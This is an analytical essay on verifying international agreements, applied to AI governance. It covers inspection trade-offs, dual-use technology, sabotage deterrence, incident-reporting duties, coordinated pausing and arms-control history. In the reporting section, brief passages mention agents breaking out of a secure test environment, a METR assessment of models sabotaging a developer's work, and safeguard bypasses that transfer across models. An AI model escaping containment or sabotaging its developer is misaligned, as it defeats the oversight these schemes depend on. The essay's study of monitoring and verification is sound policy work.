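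Coe and Vaynman model a country, B, that could arm and another, A, that monitors it. They show in an online appendix that the main results also hold if both countries can arm. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as a strike, sanctions or an arms race. B can secretly try to arm, and each attempt has some chance of success. B also chooses whether to stay closed, which leaves A to rely on its own intelligence, or to admit inspectors. Inspectors raise A's chance of detecting an attempt, but what they see may also help A in a conflict.

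A deal saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict, and A can use part of the saving to reward B for complying. B complies if

δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δλG − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ is the chance that A detects a failed one, S is the value that conflict would destroy, G is how much better off B would be if armed than if punished, k is the cost of an attempt, and δ discounts the next period. Coe and Vaynman call the lowest τ that satisfies this condition the transparency requirement.

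B can always expel the inspectors and start arming, and A can always attack while B is still open to inspection. Each country will accept peace only if it gets at least as much from peace as from its own option. If the two options are together worth more than peace, no division of the benefits will satisfy both countries.

In an invented example of how the requirements interact, peace is worth 100 in total. Conflict is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so it destroys 20. B would get 75 if it managed to arm. Each monthly attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a 10 percent chance of success, and δ is 0.99. A's own intelligence has a 5 percent chance of detecting an attempt, but a deal needs about 13 percent. Inspections can make up the difference, but each extra percentage point of detection shifts some of the value of a conflict from B to A.

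| Shift towards A per extra percentage point | Detection needed | Most that B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 16% | 36% | Yes |
| 1 | 22% | 21% | No |

The upper limit arises because B can get about 34 by expelling the inspectors and trying to arm, so A will break the deal once attacking is worth more than about 66 to A. The lower limit rises as A's chances in a conflict improve, because A then demands more from the deal, which leaves less to reward B.

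In this model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether B is arming, no matter how quickly B could arm or how slowly A would respond. With perfect monitoring, A would learn of any arming at once and respond as quickly as it would have without a deal, so it loses nothing by signing. This is less reassuring for an AI pause, because a leader that has stopped may lose ground while it restarts.

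In the model, A's signals can miss arming but never give false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results broadly unchanged, while a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain.

### Iraq and other cases

Coe and Vaynman discuss Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Inspectors had to examine the palaces and the office to be sure that the programmes had ended. Meanwhile, the United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In recordings captured after the 2003 invasion, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving way to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the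 visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites like these palaces and this office.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. A developer or state that turns inspectors away from an AI laboratory could likewise have nothing forbidden inside.

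Coe and Vaynman claim that there would have been no war without this trade-off. That is hard to establish, since Washington was already trying to remove Saddam. Fear of inspectors also doesn't fully explain why he risked invasion by a far stronger army.

Their other cases suggest that the type of weapon matters. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not air or land forces. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks had fallen. In the 1980s, American negotiators found a way to check missiles leaving a Soviet factory, using a sensor that could identify a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, though this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the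 trade-off caused.

### Technologies with civilian uses

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make this trade-off hardest. They consider how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses. This depends on whether the two look different, follow different development paths and operate in different places, and on how long it takes to convert one into the other. They also consider how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology, which they call integration. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to come across secrets unrelated to the agreement.

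| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow range of uses** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Wide range of uses** | Aircraft and warships: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons, recent drones and space systems since 1970: no agreements |

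Some technologies have moved between these groups. In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger, and American negotiators dropped the demand. Satellites moved in the opposite direction. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and by the 1980s satellites served much of the economy and the armed forces. The Reagan administration concluded that it couldn't verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons without inspections that would expose too much.

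Vaynman and Volpe examine 24 technologies, some in more than one period, and rate 23 of the 29 resulting cases as strong support for their theory. The ratings are their own, and governments may have had other reasons not to limit some technologies, such as motor vehicles.

They expect AI to fall into the worst group. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike, and telling them apart will require access to their inner workings. Governments will refuse that access because so many other systems will depend on AI. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of which AI systems states possess, but acknowledge that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. A response that late would be little use against a breakout.

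Their prediction goes beyond their evidence, because they exclude technologies that only enable or improve weapons, and they largely describe AI as one of these. A pause would also restrict training whatever its purpose, so inspectors wouldn't have to distinguish military models from civilian ones, but they would have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work on the same chips, which is also difficult. A limit on the number of advanced chips might be much easier to check, because chips are physical objects and large data centres are hard to hide.

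### What inspectors of AI would learn

How much inspectors would learn by accident depends on what the agreement limits.

| What inspectors check | What else they might learn |
|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Total computing power, shortages and possible targets |
| Electricity use | How busy a site is and when a large project begins |
| Whether chips are training a model or serving customers | Model size, training methods and the identity of military users |
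| Whether a model is safe | Its weaknesses, its safeguards and perhaps the model itself |

Privacy-preserving verification aims to give inspectors the answer in the left-hand column without the information on the right. In one possible check on training, the developer stores records of its code, data and intermediate results, and gives inspectors a short cryptographic fingerprint of each record. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the record's contents, but it would no longer match if the developer changed the record later. Inspectors choose some records at random, and a sealed computer that both sides have examined repeats that part of the work. It reports only whether the results match and whether the work was permitted. If 1 percent of the records were false, checking 300 random records would expose at least one false record about 95 percent of the time.

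Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), conclude that states could eventually combine six largely independent verification approaches, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They warn that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against determined attack.

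Each side would also have to trust that the other wasn't using the equipment to spy on it. In their work on chips with built-in controls, Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency had planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards. They propose a joint design project in which each bloc would have to justify every choice, making a hidden flaw harder to introduce. Without such a project, each bloc might build the protective casing for the other's chips, which would give each a reason to make the casing hard to break into. The blocs could also place one bloc's casing inside another's. Such duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from perhaps 5 percent of a chip's cost to 10 percent, an increase they think the proposal could survive.

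A neutral body could instead see everything and report only whether a country is complying. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the body was impartial and that neither could infiltrate it. The CIA's reported use of the UN inspections in Iraq would make that hard to believe.

In the worked example, these methods could move a country from the bottom row of the table to the middle one. They help most to protect secrets about models and methods. They do much less to hide where the computing power is, because checks on declared training are of little use until inspectors have accounted for all the chips. The registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres that Aarne and Petrie propose would be very useful to a government planning an attack.

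### When a warning invites an attack

A country that learns early of a rival's bid for dominance may still have time to stop it by force. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study preventive war, an attack to stop a rival from becoming more powerful. If rivals can see a state's military investments, the threat of attack deters it from any that would cause a large and rapid shift in power, and peace prevails. If the investments can stay hidden, the state may try to complete them before anyone notices. Its rivals know this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

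Debs and Monteiro also find that the more effective preventive attacks are, the more likely they are to hit states that aren't arming. Coe and Vaynman add that a state could avoid such an attack by opening itself to inspection, unless it fears that its rival would exploit what the inspectors saw. The security cost of monitoring can therefore cause preventive war.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva calls the delay between investing in weapons and gaining power from them the model's main innovation, because an attacker can strike during that delay. In an AI race, a leader that has months to restart its own programme could also use that time to attack its rival's.

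Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival gained a decisive lead and 20 by attacking, and an attack would prevent the larger loss 80 percent of the time. Attacking is worthwhile if the chance that the rival is breaking out exceeds 20/80, or 25 percent. Suppose also that the government initially puts that chance at 5 percent, and that its monitoring detects 90 percent of breakouts but gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is no breakout. A single alarm then raises the estimate to 32 percent, so the government attacks even though the rival is probably not breaking out.

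If a second, independent check of the same quality also raises an alarm, the estimated probability of a breakout rises to 81 percent; if it doesn't, the estimate falls back to 5 percent. Waiting for the second check cuts the chance of attacking an innocent rival from 9.5 percent to just under 1 percent, while the chance of attacking a real breakout falls only from 4.5 to about 4 percent.

But if attacking reduced the government's payoff by 3 instead of 20, the government would attack whenever it saw more than a 3.75 percent chance of a breakout, so it wouldn't wait for an alarm. Effective sabotage that does little harm to the attacker could therefore be dangerous, even if it made deterrence more credible.

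Uncertainty can also discourage an attack. *Peaceful Uncertainty* examines uncertainty about how far the balance of power will shift, rather than about whether a rival is arming, which is the subject of *Known Unknowns*. Its model suggests that states that keep revising their estimates and allow for error are less likely to fight than earlier theories predicted, and data on power shifts and wars between states offer some support. A government unsure whether a few months' lead in AI would be decisive has less reason to risk a war over it, although a convincing warning could remove that doubt.

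### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a strategy for AI based on the threat of attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that a state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

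If a second racing country would add so much danger that nobody would believe a government's threat to race, a threat of sabotage might still deter a rival's breakout. Disabling the rival's project would remove some of the danger, and might take less time than restarting the government's own programme. But it would risk a war, and a project that survived might become harder to find.

Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that deterrence depends on states seeing each other's progress accurately. They might miss a real bid for dominance or attack a harmless project. The threshold for acting is unclear because AI capability grows gradually, and training an ordinary commercial model can look much like preparing for a breakout. A government that intended no harm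 might not know how far it could advance its AI without provoking an attack.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, argues that deterrence can work without perfectly clear red lines. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already recommended that states build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. It also suggested that AI systems might one day inspect a project and report only whether it was complying. Vague thresholds may well make a cautious government stay far below them, but they help less when that government needs to convince a frightened rival that it has done so.

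### Time to check an alarm

Early detection makes a mistaken attack less likely if governments use the extra time to investigate. Suppose a secret programme needs six months to become decisive and a rival needs one month to disable it. An alarm at the end of the first month gives the rival four months to investigate before it must act. An alarm at the end of the fifth month leaves no time to investigate, so the rival has to decide immediately on whatever evidence it has. Early detection may also deter the programme from starting, as in Debs and Monteiro's transparent case.

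Fast detection adds to the danger if the alarm is unreliable and the response is immediate. It can also add to the danger by revealing a project while it is still easy to attack, for example when all its chips are in one building. If the accused state learns of the alarm, it may expect an attack and disperse its chips, speed up its work or strike first.

An agreement could reduce these dangers by giving inspectors the right to visit within days of an alarm and barring any attack until they had reported. The waiting period would have to be shorter than the time left to stop a real breakout, so it would have to shrink as computing power grew. The accused state would also need a way to prove its innocence without exposing its other secrets. Iraq had no such way, because the inspections that might have cleared it would also have shown its enemies how to reach Saddam.

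## What a duty to report does to the incentive to look, to tell and to stop

Outsiders may not learn of a near miss inside a laboratory unless the developer discloses it. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell an authority, other developers or the public about an incident within a set time.

A duty to report affects whether developers look for a problem, whether they report it, and whether they stop work because of it. Because these are separate decisions, the duty could bring incidents into the open and also discourage developers from looking for them.

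### Whether to tell

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) added self-reporting to the usual economic model of law enforcement, in which an authority catches only some offenders. An offender with a 20 percent chance of paying a penalty of 100 expects to lose 20. If the authority charges just under 20 to anyone who comes forward, offenders do slightly better by reporting, and the expected penalty for breaking the rule barely changes. The authority saves the effort of finding them, and people who dislike risk prefer a small certain penalty to a gamble on a large one.

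A developer facing the same odds reports an incident only if reporting costs it less than 20 in total, including any fine, lost customers and leaked secrets. If better monitoring raises the chance of discovery to 50 percent, the developer will report at a cost of up to 50. But if the law imposes the full penalty of 100 even on developers that report, a developer never gains by reporting unless discovery is certain.

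A penalty also deters more when discovery is faster. At the discount rate of 10 percent a month used earlier, a 20 percent chance of paying 100 a year from now costs a developer about 6 today. If the payment would come after a month, the cost is about 18.

Reports also make monitoring more effective. Suppose ten developers have each had an incident, and a regulator has the staff to investigate two of them. Reporting would cost six developers 15 each and the other four 40 each. With a penalty of 100, a developer that stays silent would pay 20 on average, so the first six report. The regulator can then investigate two of the remaining four, which raises their average penalty for silence to 50, so they report as well.

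With a penalty of 60, this process never starts, because a developer that stays silent expects to lose only 12. But if all ten were already reporting, a developer that went silent would certainly be investigated, so all ten would keep reporting. A regulator might therefore need heavier penalties or more investigators at first than later. It would also have to check some reports, since a developer might admit to a minor incident to avoid an investigation that would uncover a serious one.

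Reporting can carry serious risks. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) describes companies' fears that recipients with poor security will leak their trade secrets or damage their reputations. Whoever reports could even be prosecuted, for example if they had to make a controlled substance to confirm what a model can do. The same paper found that employees and outside evaluators had no whistleblower protection, and that many had signed non-disclosure agreements. Protecting these people would make companies more likely to report, because staff might otherwise do it first. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, suggest that protection could cover more than breaches of the law, since a company can ignore its own safety policy without committing one.

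Near misses are the hardest incidents to uncover because they leave no victims and perhaps only a few employees know about them. If the chance of discovery is 2 percent, the developer's expected loss from silence is only 2. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) doubt that any voluntary system would persuade developers to share near misses that could hurt their reputations. They recommend mandatory disclosure of severe incidents and a voluntary, anonymised database. By their own reasoning, this arrangement would probably miss many near misses unless "severe" includes them. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), a single clause can determine whether California's law requires a developer to report an event that has harmed nobody.

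### Whether to look

A developer can't report what it doesn't know. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that a seller with a duty to disclose can escape liability by disclosing information or by never acquiring it. AI developers can easily avoid learning about failures in their systems. Trout and colleagues explain that AI agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong results. Finding these failures takes deliberate monitoring, which a developer can choose not to do.

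Looking less is sometimes better. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that sellers spend too much on information if they can keep it to themselves. In Harvard Law School's example, an owner who hires a surveyor can use good news to raise the price and ignore bad news. A duty to disclose removes this excess spending. But Bar-Gill and Porat, in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, show that the duty no longer gives the best result if owners know more than buyers before they investigate, as AI developers usually do.

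Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a case closer to AI. If disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good test results and hide bad ones. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding a bad result from one that never tested, so testing is fairly safe for the firm. If firms must publish every result, a bad one hurts them more, so they test less. Either rule can be better for society, because firms with a duty to disclose share more of what they know but also learn less about their products.

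In a hypothetical example, a developer can run up to ten safety tests, costing from 1 to 10 each. Each test has a 10 percent chance of finding a different serious fault, and fixing a fault saves the developer 65 in later losses. If the developer has to report the fault, it loses 40, half in penalties and half in lost customers and investors. A test is therefore worth 0.1 × 65 = 6.5 to the developer without a duty to report and 0.1 × (65 − 40) = 2.5 with one.

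| Rule | Value of a test to the developer | Tests run | Faults found, on average | Faults reported, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 6.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Duty to report | 2.5 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Duty to report, no penalty for reporters | 4.5 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Duty to report, no penalty, confidential reports | 6.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Duty to report and to run the six cheapest tests | 2.5 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

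The plain duty cuts testing by two thirds, but it may still be worthwhile because other developers can learn from the reports. Without the duty, the developer fixes 0.6 faults on average and tells nobody. The duty lowers that average to 0.2. If the other developers would not have found the faults themselves, the duty still leads to more repairs overall when more than two of them have the same fault and fix it. Bommasani and colleagues note that methods of getting past one language model's safeguards have worked on many others. The case for a duty is therefore stronger for weaknesses that many models share than for one company's mistakes.

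Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that a duty to test would solve the problem completely if regulators knew exactly what to require, but in practice regulators don't. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. A list of AI tests would probably go out of date much faster. In the example, the developer also loses money on four of the six required tests, so it has reason to do them badly. If an outside evaluator ran the tests, it would have less reason to avoid finding problems.

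A safe harbour spares developers some or all of the penalties for problems they report, which makes it less risky to look for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one for companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exceptions for some serious or bad-faith cases. The auditing condition rewards companies for looking. The exceptions matter because a generous safe harbour can make developers careless. A developer that expects to lose 20 from an incident has more reason to prevent it than one that can report it and lose only 5.

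Near misses are a good case for leniency because they leave nobody to compensate. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests liability protection or regulatory credit for firms that disclose them. It also recommends deadlines for mandatory reports, from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. Without a deadline, a developer could stay silent and claim liability protection only when discovery looked likely.

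Bommasani and colleagues instead propose exempting developers from mandatory reporting if they test enough before release and publish a summary. This would encourage early testing, but regulators could miss whatever went wrong after release. That seems a poor trade-off for systems whose most worrying behaviour may appear only in use.

Liability law could also change the result. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, customers then don't need risk information because they will be compensated anyway, so a duty to disclose makes no difference. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than its developer owns, so this result is little help for the worst risks. Under negligence rules, where a firm pays only if it was careless, the original problem remains. Trout and colleagues describe companies suppressing investigation findings to avoid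 creating evidence of negligence, and cite signs of this in cyber insurance.

### Whether to stop

A report of a serious incident gives rivals a reason to stop, because continuing may be riskier than they thought. But it also suggests that the developer that reported it may soon slow down, which gives rivals a reason to continue, because they could take its customers.

Suppose a rival gets 10 if it and the reporter both pause, 16 if only the reporter pauses, 3 if only the rival pauses and 8 if both continue. A disaster is possible if either continues, and it would reduce the rival's payoff to zero. The next table gives the rival's expected payoffs.

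| Chance of disaster if anyone continues | Both pause | Only the reporter pauses | Only the rival pauses | Both continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 14.4 | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 10 | 8.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

If the reporter pauses, the rival pauses too only when it thinks the chance of disaster is above 37.5 percent, so it continues at an estimate of 10 percent and pauses at 50 percent. If the reporter continues, the rival continues at either estimate, because by pausing alone it would lose customers without removing the danger. In this example, an alarming report leads the rival to stop only if the reporter stops too.

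The rival may also believe that only the reporter's systems have the fault. If it puts the chance of disaster at 50 percent with the fault and 10 percent without it, it will pause only once it is about 69 percent sure that its own systems have the fault too. Persuading it may take a detailed account of what failed and why, the information the reporter least wants to share.

A developer that reports that its agents broke out of a secure test environment reveals a weakness in its security, but it can also show rivals how capable its agents are. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a rival that learns the race is close may take more risks. If reports reliably made others stop, a developer that had fallen behind could also exaggerate an incident to slow the leader. An independent investigation would make this harder.

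### Regulators, rivals and the public

A confidential report to a regulator does the developer the least harm, but rivals that don't hear about the incident can't fix the same fault or decide to stop because of it. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies pass on anonymised findings that other developers could use.

It is hard to keep reports anonymous when there are only a few developers. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends that standard reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. With perhaps five leading developers and a few serious incidents a year, hardly any category would contain enough. The rest of the industry could often guess which company had reported, especially if that company had just stopped work. Engineers would also learn little from broad categories about how to repair a fault.

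Reporting directly to other developers gets the technical details to people who can use them. It also gives competitors the most valuable information, and companies that discuss their plans in detail may break competition law.

Public reports reach customers, investors and legislators, who can put pressure on both the reporter and its rivals. They also do the most damage to the reporter's reputation, and attackers can read them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that describing particular safeguards, or how a developer tests them, could reveal security weaknesses. It suggests giving the public only high-level summaries of how a developer uses its models internally, to protect proprietary methods. A trusted assessor can see more. Anthropic, for example, shared internal documents with METR and answered its questions for a report on the risk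 of Anthropic's models sabotaging the company's work.

Different recipients can receive different versions of a report. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general lessons widely and keeping detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. The versions could also go out at different times, to the regulator immediately, to other developers as soon as they can act on the warning, and to the public once those developers have fixed the fault.

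Rivals deciding whether to stop need to know that the danger is serious, that their own systems probably share it, and that the reporter has stopped, but they may not need all the technical details. A regulator or evaluator they trusted could confirm these three points without publishing a description of the fault.

### Tying a report to a joint pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers agree to pause work together in response to a warning. Developers test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its research and development, and the other developers receive a warning and pause related work. Developers then study the capability and introduce precautions, and they resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. Because a failed test triggers the pause, the scheme could work before an accident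 happens.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. In the loosest, each developer pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In another, developers agree to pause under certain conditions. In a third, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails its tests. In the strictest, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

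A developer loses much less by reporting a dangerous result if the report leads to a joint pause, because it doesn't lose customers to a rival. If the payoffs in the last table apply to the reporter too, pausing alone is worth only 2.7 to it when the chance of disaster is 10 percent, while a joint pause is worth 10.

The effect on the incentive to look is less favourable. A failed test now stops the whole industry, so a developer that doubts the danger has reason to choose easy tests, and its rivals have reason to hope it does. This incentive is a serious weakness of the two versions that leave testing to the developers. A shared auditor or a legal duty to test gives developers less choice over the tests.

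False alarms would also be disruptive. Suppose five developers each test four times a year and each round has a 5 percent chance of wrongly finding a dangerous capability. The industry would then pause needlessly about once a year on average. If a pause required a second, independent test of the same quality to confirm the result, the chance of a needless pause in a year would fall from 64 percent to about 5 percent. But confirmation takes time, and each developer might also keep working until it could see that the others had stopped, as in *Racing to Ruin*. The shared auditor could help by checking that everyone had stopped.

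Alaga and Schuett think the scheme is promising but see competition law as a major obstacle. Competitors that agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, even if their motive is safety. Like the airlines' fare system described earlier, coordinated pausing would help competitors watch and respond to each other. Companies run less legal risk if they pause independently or because the law requires it than if they pause under a private agreement. A shared auditor reduces direct contact between rivals, but their promise to stop together is still an agreement. Trout and colleagues mention that regulators have granted exemptions from competition law to help companies share information. A similar exemption for pausing could cover the trigger, the length of the pause and the conditions for resuming, while still forbidding discussion of prices or customers.

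Developers have since taken up the warning part of the scheme more readily than the joint pause. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement doesn't require anyone to stop. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* likewise focuses on getting warnings to government. In 2026, OpenAI paused after the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic delayed its next training run, but each company made that decision on its own.

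Irving objects that conditional promises rest on ambiguous evidence. When an auditor's test triggers a pause, this objection applies less to the start of the pause than to its end. Every developer will want to resume, and someone must judge whether the new precautions are good enough. If the developers judge for themselves, each may worry that another will resume first.

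## What arms control shows about detection and response

An arms agreement can fail because nobody notices a violation, because others notice but do little about it, or because a party leaves. Faster detection directly addresses only the first of these problems. The records of five agreements made since 1958 show fairly well when a violation or its preparation began, when others knew, when they said so, and how they responded.

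### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In 1958 the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty, though they had not signed any agreement to stop. As a speaker reminded the US Senate in the debate printed in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union and the United States had each announced that it would stop, and the United States had offered to do so for only a year.

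The nuclear testing moratorium had no inspections, so the United States couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union was cheating. In July 1961 the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky and a panel of scientists told President Kennedy that some suspicious Soviet activity was equally consistent with secret tests and with other technical work. In their summary, published in the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, they warned that small underground explosions would probably escape detection. If the United States kept to the moratorium, three or four years of extensive secret testing could give the Soviet Union better warheads.

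The Soviet Union instead prepared in secret and then tested openly. In November 1961, American officials reconstructed the timetable in a meeting recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament*. By their account, Soviet designers had worked hard since 1958, the logistics had probably begun in the spring of 1961, and the heavy build-up at the northern test site had probably begun in July. Moscow announced its decision to test on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, American intelligence had learned of the announcement beforehand, and the White House replied about two hours after it. The tests began on 1 September, and the Soviet Union carried out more than 40 in two months.

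Kennedy authorised underground tests on 5 September 1961, and the first took place ten days later. But his weapons laboratories needed atmospheric tests for much of their work, and the atmospheric tests didn't begin until late April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet series began. The moratorium had caused some of this delay. The laboratories had learned all they could from their 1958 tests, and in May 1961 officials had refused a laboratory's request to start preparing the Nevada site because the subject was too sensitive.

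In the televised address *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said the United States couldn't simply stay ready to test in case another country broke an agreement. He argued that good scientists wouldn't keep working on an experiment that might never happen, and that large laboratories couldn't stay alert while they waited. His administration had considered this option and found it impossible.

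Kennedy's advisers couldn't find a treaty clause that would stop secret preparations for nuclear tests. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, would have accepted a freeze on weapons technology, but he worried that the Soviet Union would spend the first years of a treaty preparing another series of tests. When a colleague suggested that the United States could prepare too, Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy answered that it would be hard to prepare for something the country had promised not to do. Time's *The Atom Decision to Test* reported that by early 1962 Kennedy wanted inspectors to look for preparations as well as tests.

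The slow response did limited damage. Kennedy said that the Soviet tests hadn't given Moscow nuclear superiority, though another series might if the West stood still. Mistrust may also have contributed to the moratorium's collapse. In the Office of the Historian's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), American intelligence analysts judged that in early 1961 Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume testing first. A government that expects its rival to resume has reason to prepare its own tests, and to outsiders those preparations look the same as a plan to break the moratorium first.

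### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no verification system. Britain's draft had included on-site checks, which the United States and the Soviet Union removed (Leitenberg, 2014, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*). At the end of 1971, a few months before signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union was therefore in breach from the day the convention took effect in March 1975. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

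The first strong hint came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, next to a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States raised the outbreak publicly in 1980 but couldn't prove what had caused it. Firm evidence of the wider programme came in October 1989, more than 14 years into the violation, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain.

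Britain and the United States took another six months to confront Moscow. President Bush met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in December 1989 and didn't mention the subject. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the two men had many other pressing issues, including the future of Germany. The British and American ambassadors delivered a private protest on 14 May 1990. Leitenberg counts as many as 15 occasions over the next 14 months when Western leaders and officials unsuccessfully pressed the Soviet leadership to close the programme.

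Soviet documents show how earlier denials made it harder to confess. When the foreign ministry proposed a little more openness in January 1990, the defence minister objected that this would contradict everything Moscow had said before. The official in charge gave Gorbachev a misleading account. Western experts visited some sites in 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to end it, but kept on the officers who ran it. Talks on access to the military laboratories ended in 1996, and three of them were still closed to outsiders in 2014.

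Late detection clearly mattered here, but inspectors still couldn't get into the military sites seven years after the forbidden work became known. The accident at Sverdlovsk also shows a limit of reporting duties. An honest report would have exposed that work, so the people with the facts had a strong reason to lie.

Until 1971, American agencies used a double agent to convince Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its biological weapons programme, which it had ended. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this deception hadn't influenced the Soviet decision to cheat. It was still reckless just before a treaty that relied on trust.

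### The missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger monitoring. The United States and the Soviet Union banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and destroyed almost 2,700 of them. The Acronym Institute counts 1,391 inspections between 1988 and 2001, as well as round-the-clock monitoring at missile assembly plants. The annual quota of short-notice visits fell from 20 to 15 and then to 10, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and the inspections ended as planned in 2001.

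A few years later Russia started work on a forbidden missile, the 9M729. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* described in 2018 how Russia had disguised the tests. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher at ranges under 500 kilometres. Each kind of test could pass as legal, and only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see that Russia had a mobile weapon of forbidden range.

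The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives most of the dates. American officials had concerns by 2008, told members of Congress about them in late 2011, raised them with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty in July 2014. Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. The United States announced in October 2018 that it would withdraw from the treaty and did so in August 2019, about eleven years after its first suspicions.

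It isn't clear how much of the early delay was hesitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, written when the accusation became public, suggests that analysts may have disagreed about the missile's range, or that Russia may not have tested it beyond the limit until 2012 or 2013. Coats' later account of the two launchers would help explain a long disagreement among analysts. Monitoring produced a suspicion within a few years of the programme's start, but it took several more years to turn that suspicion into a charge.

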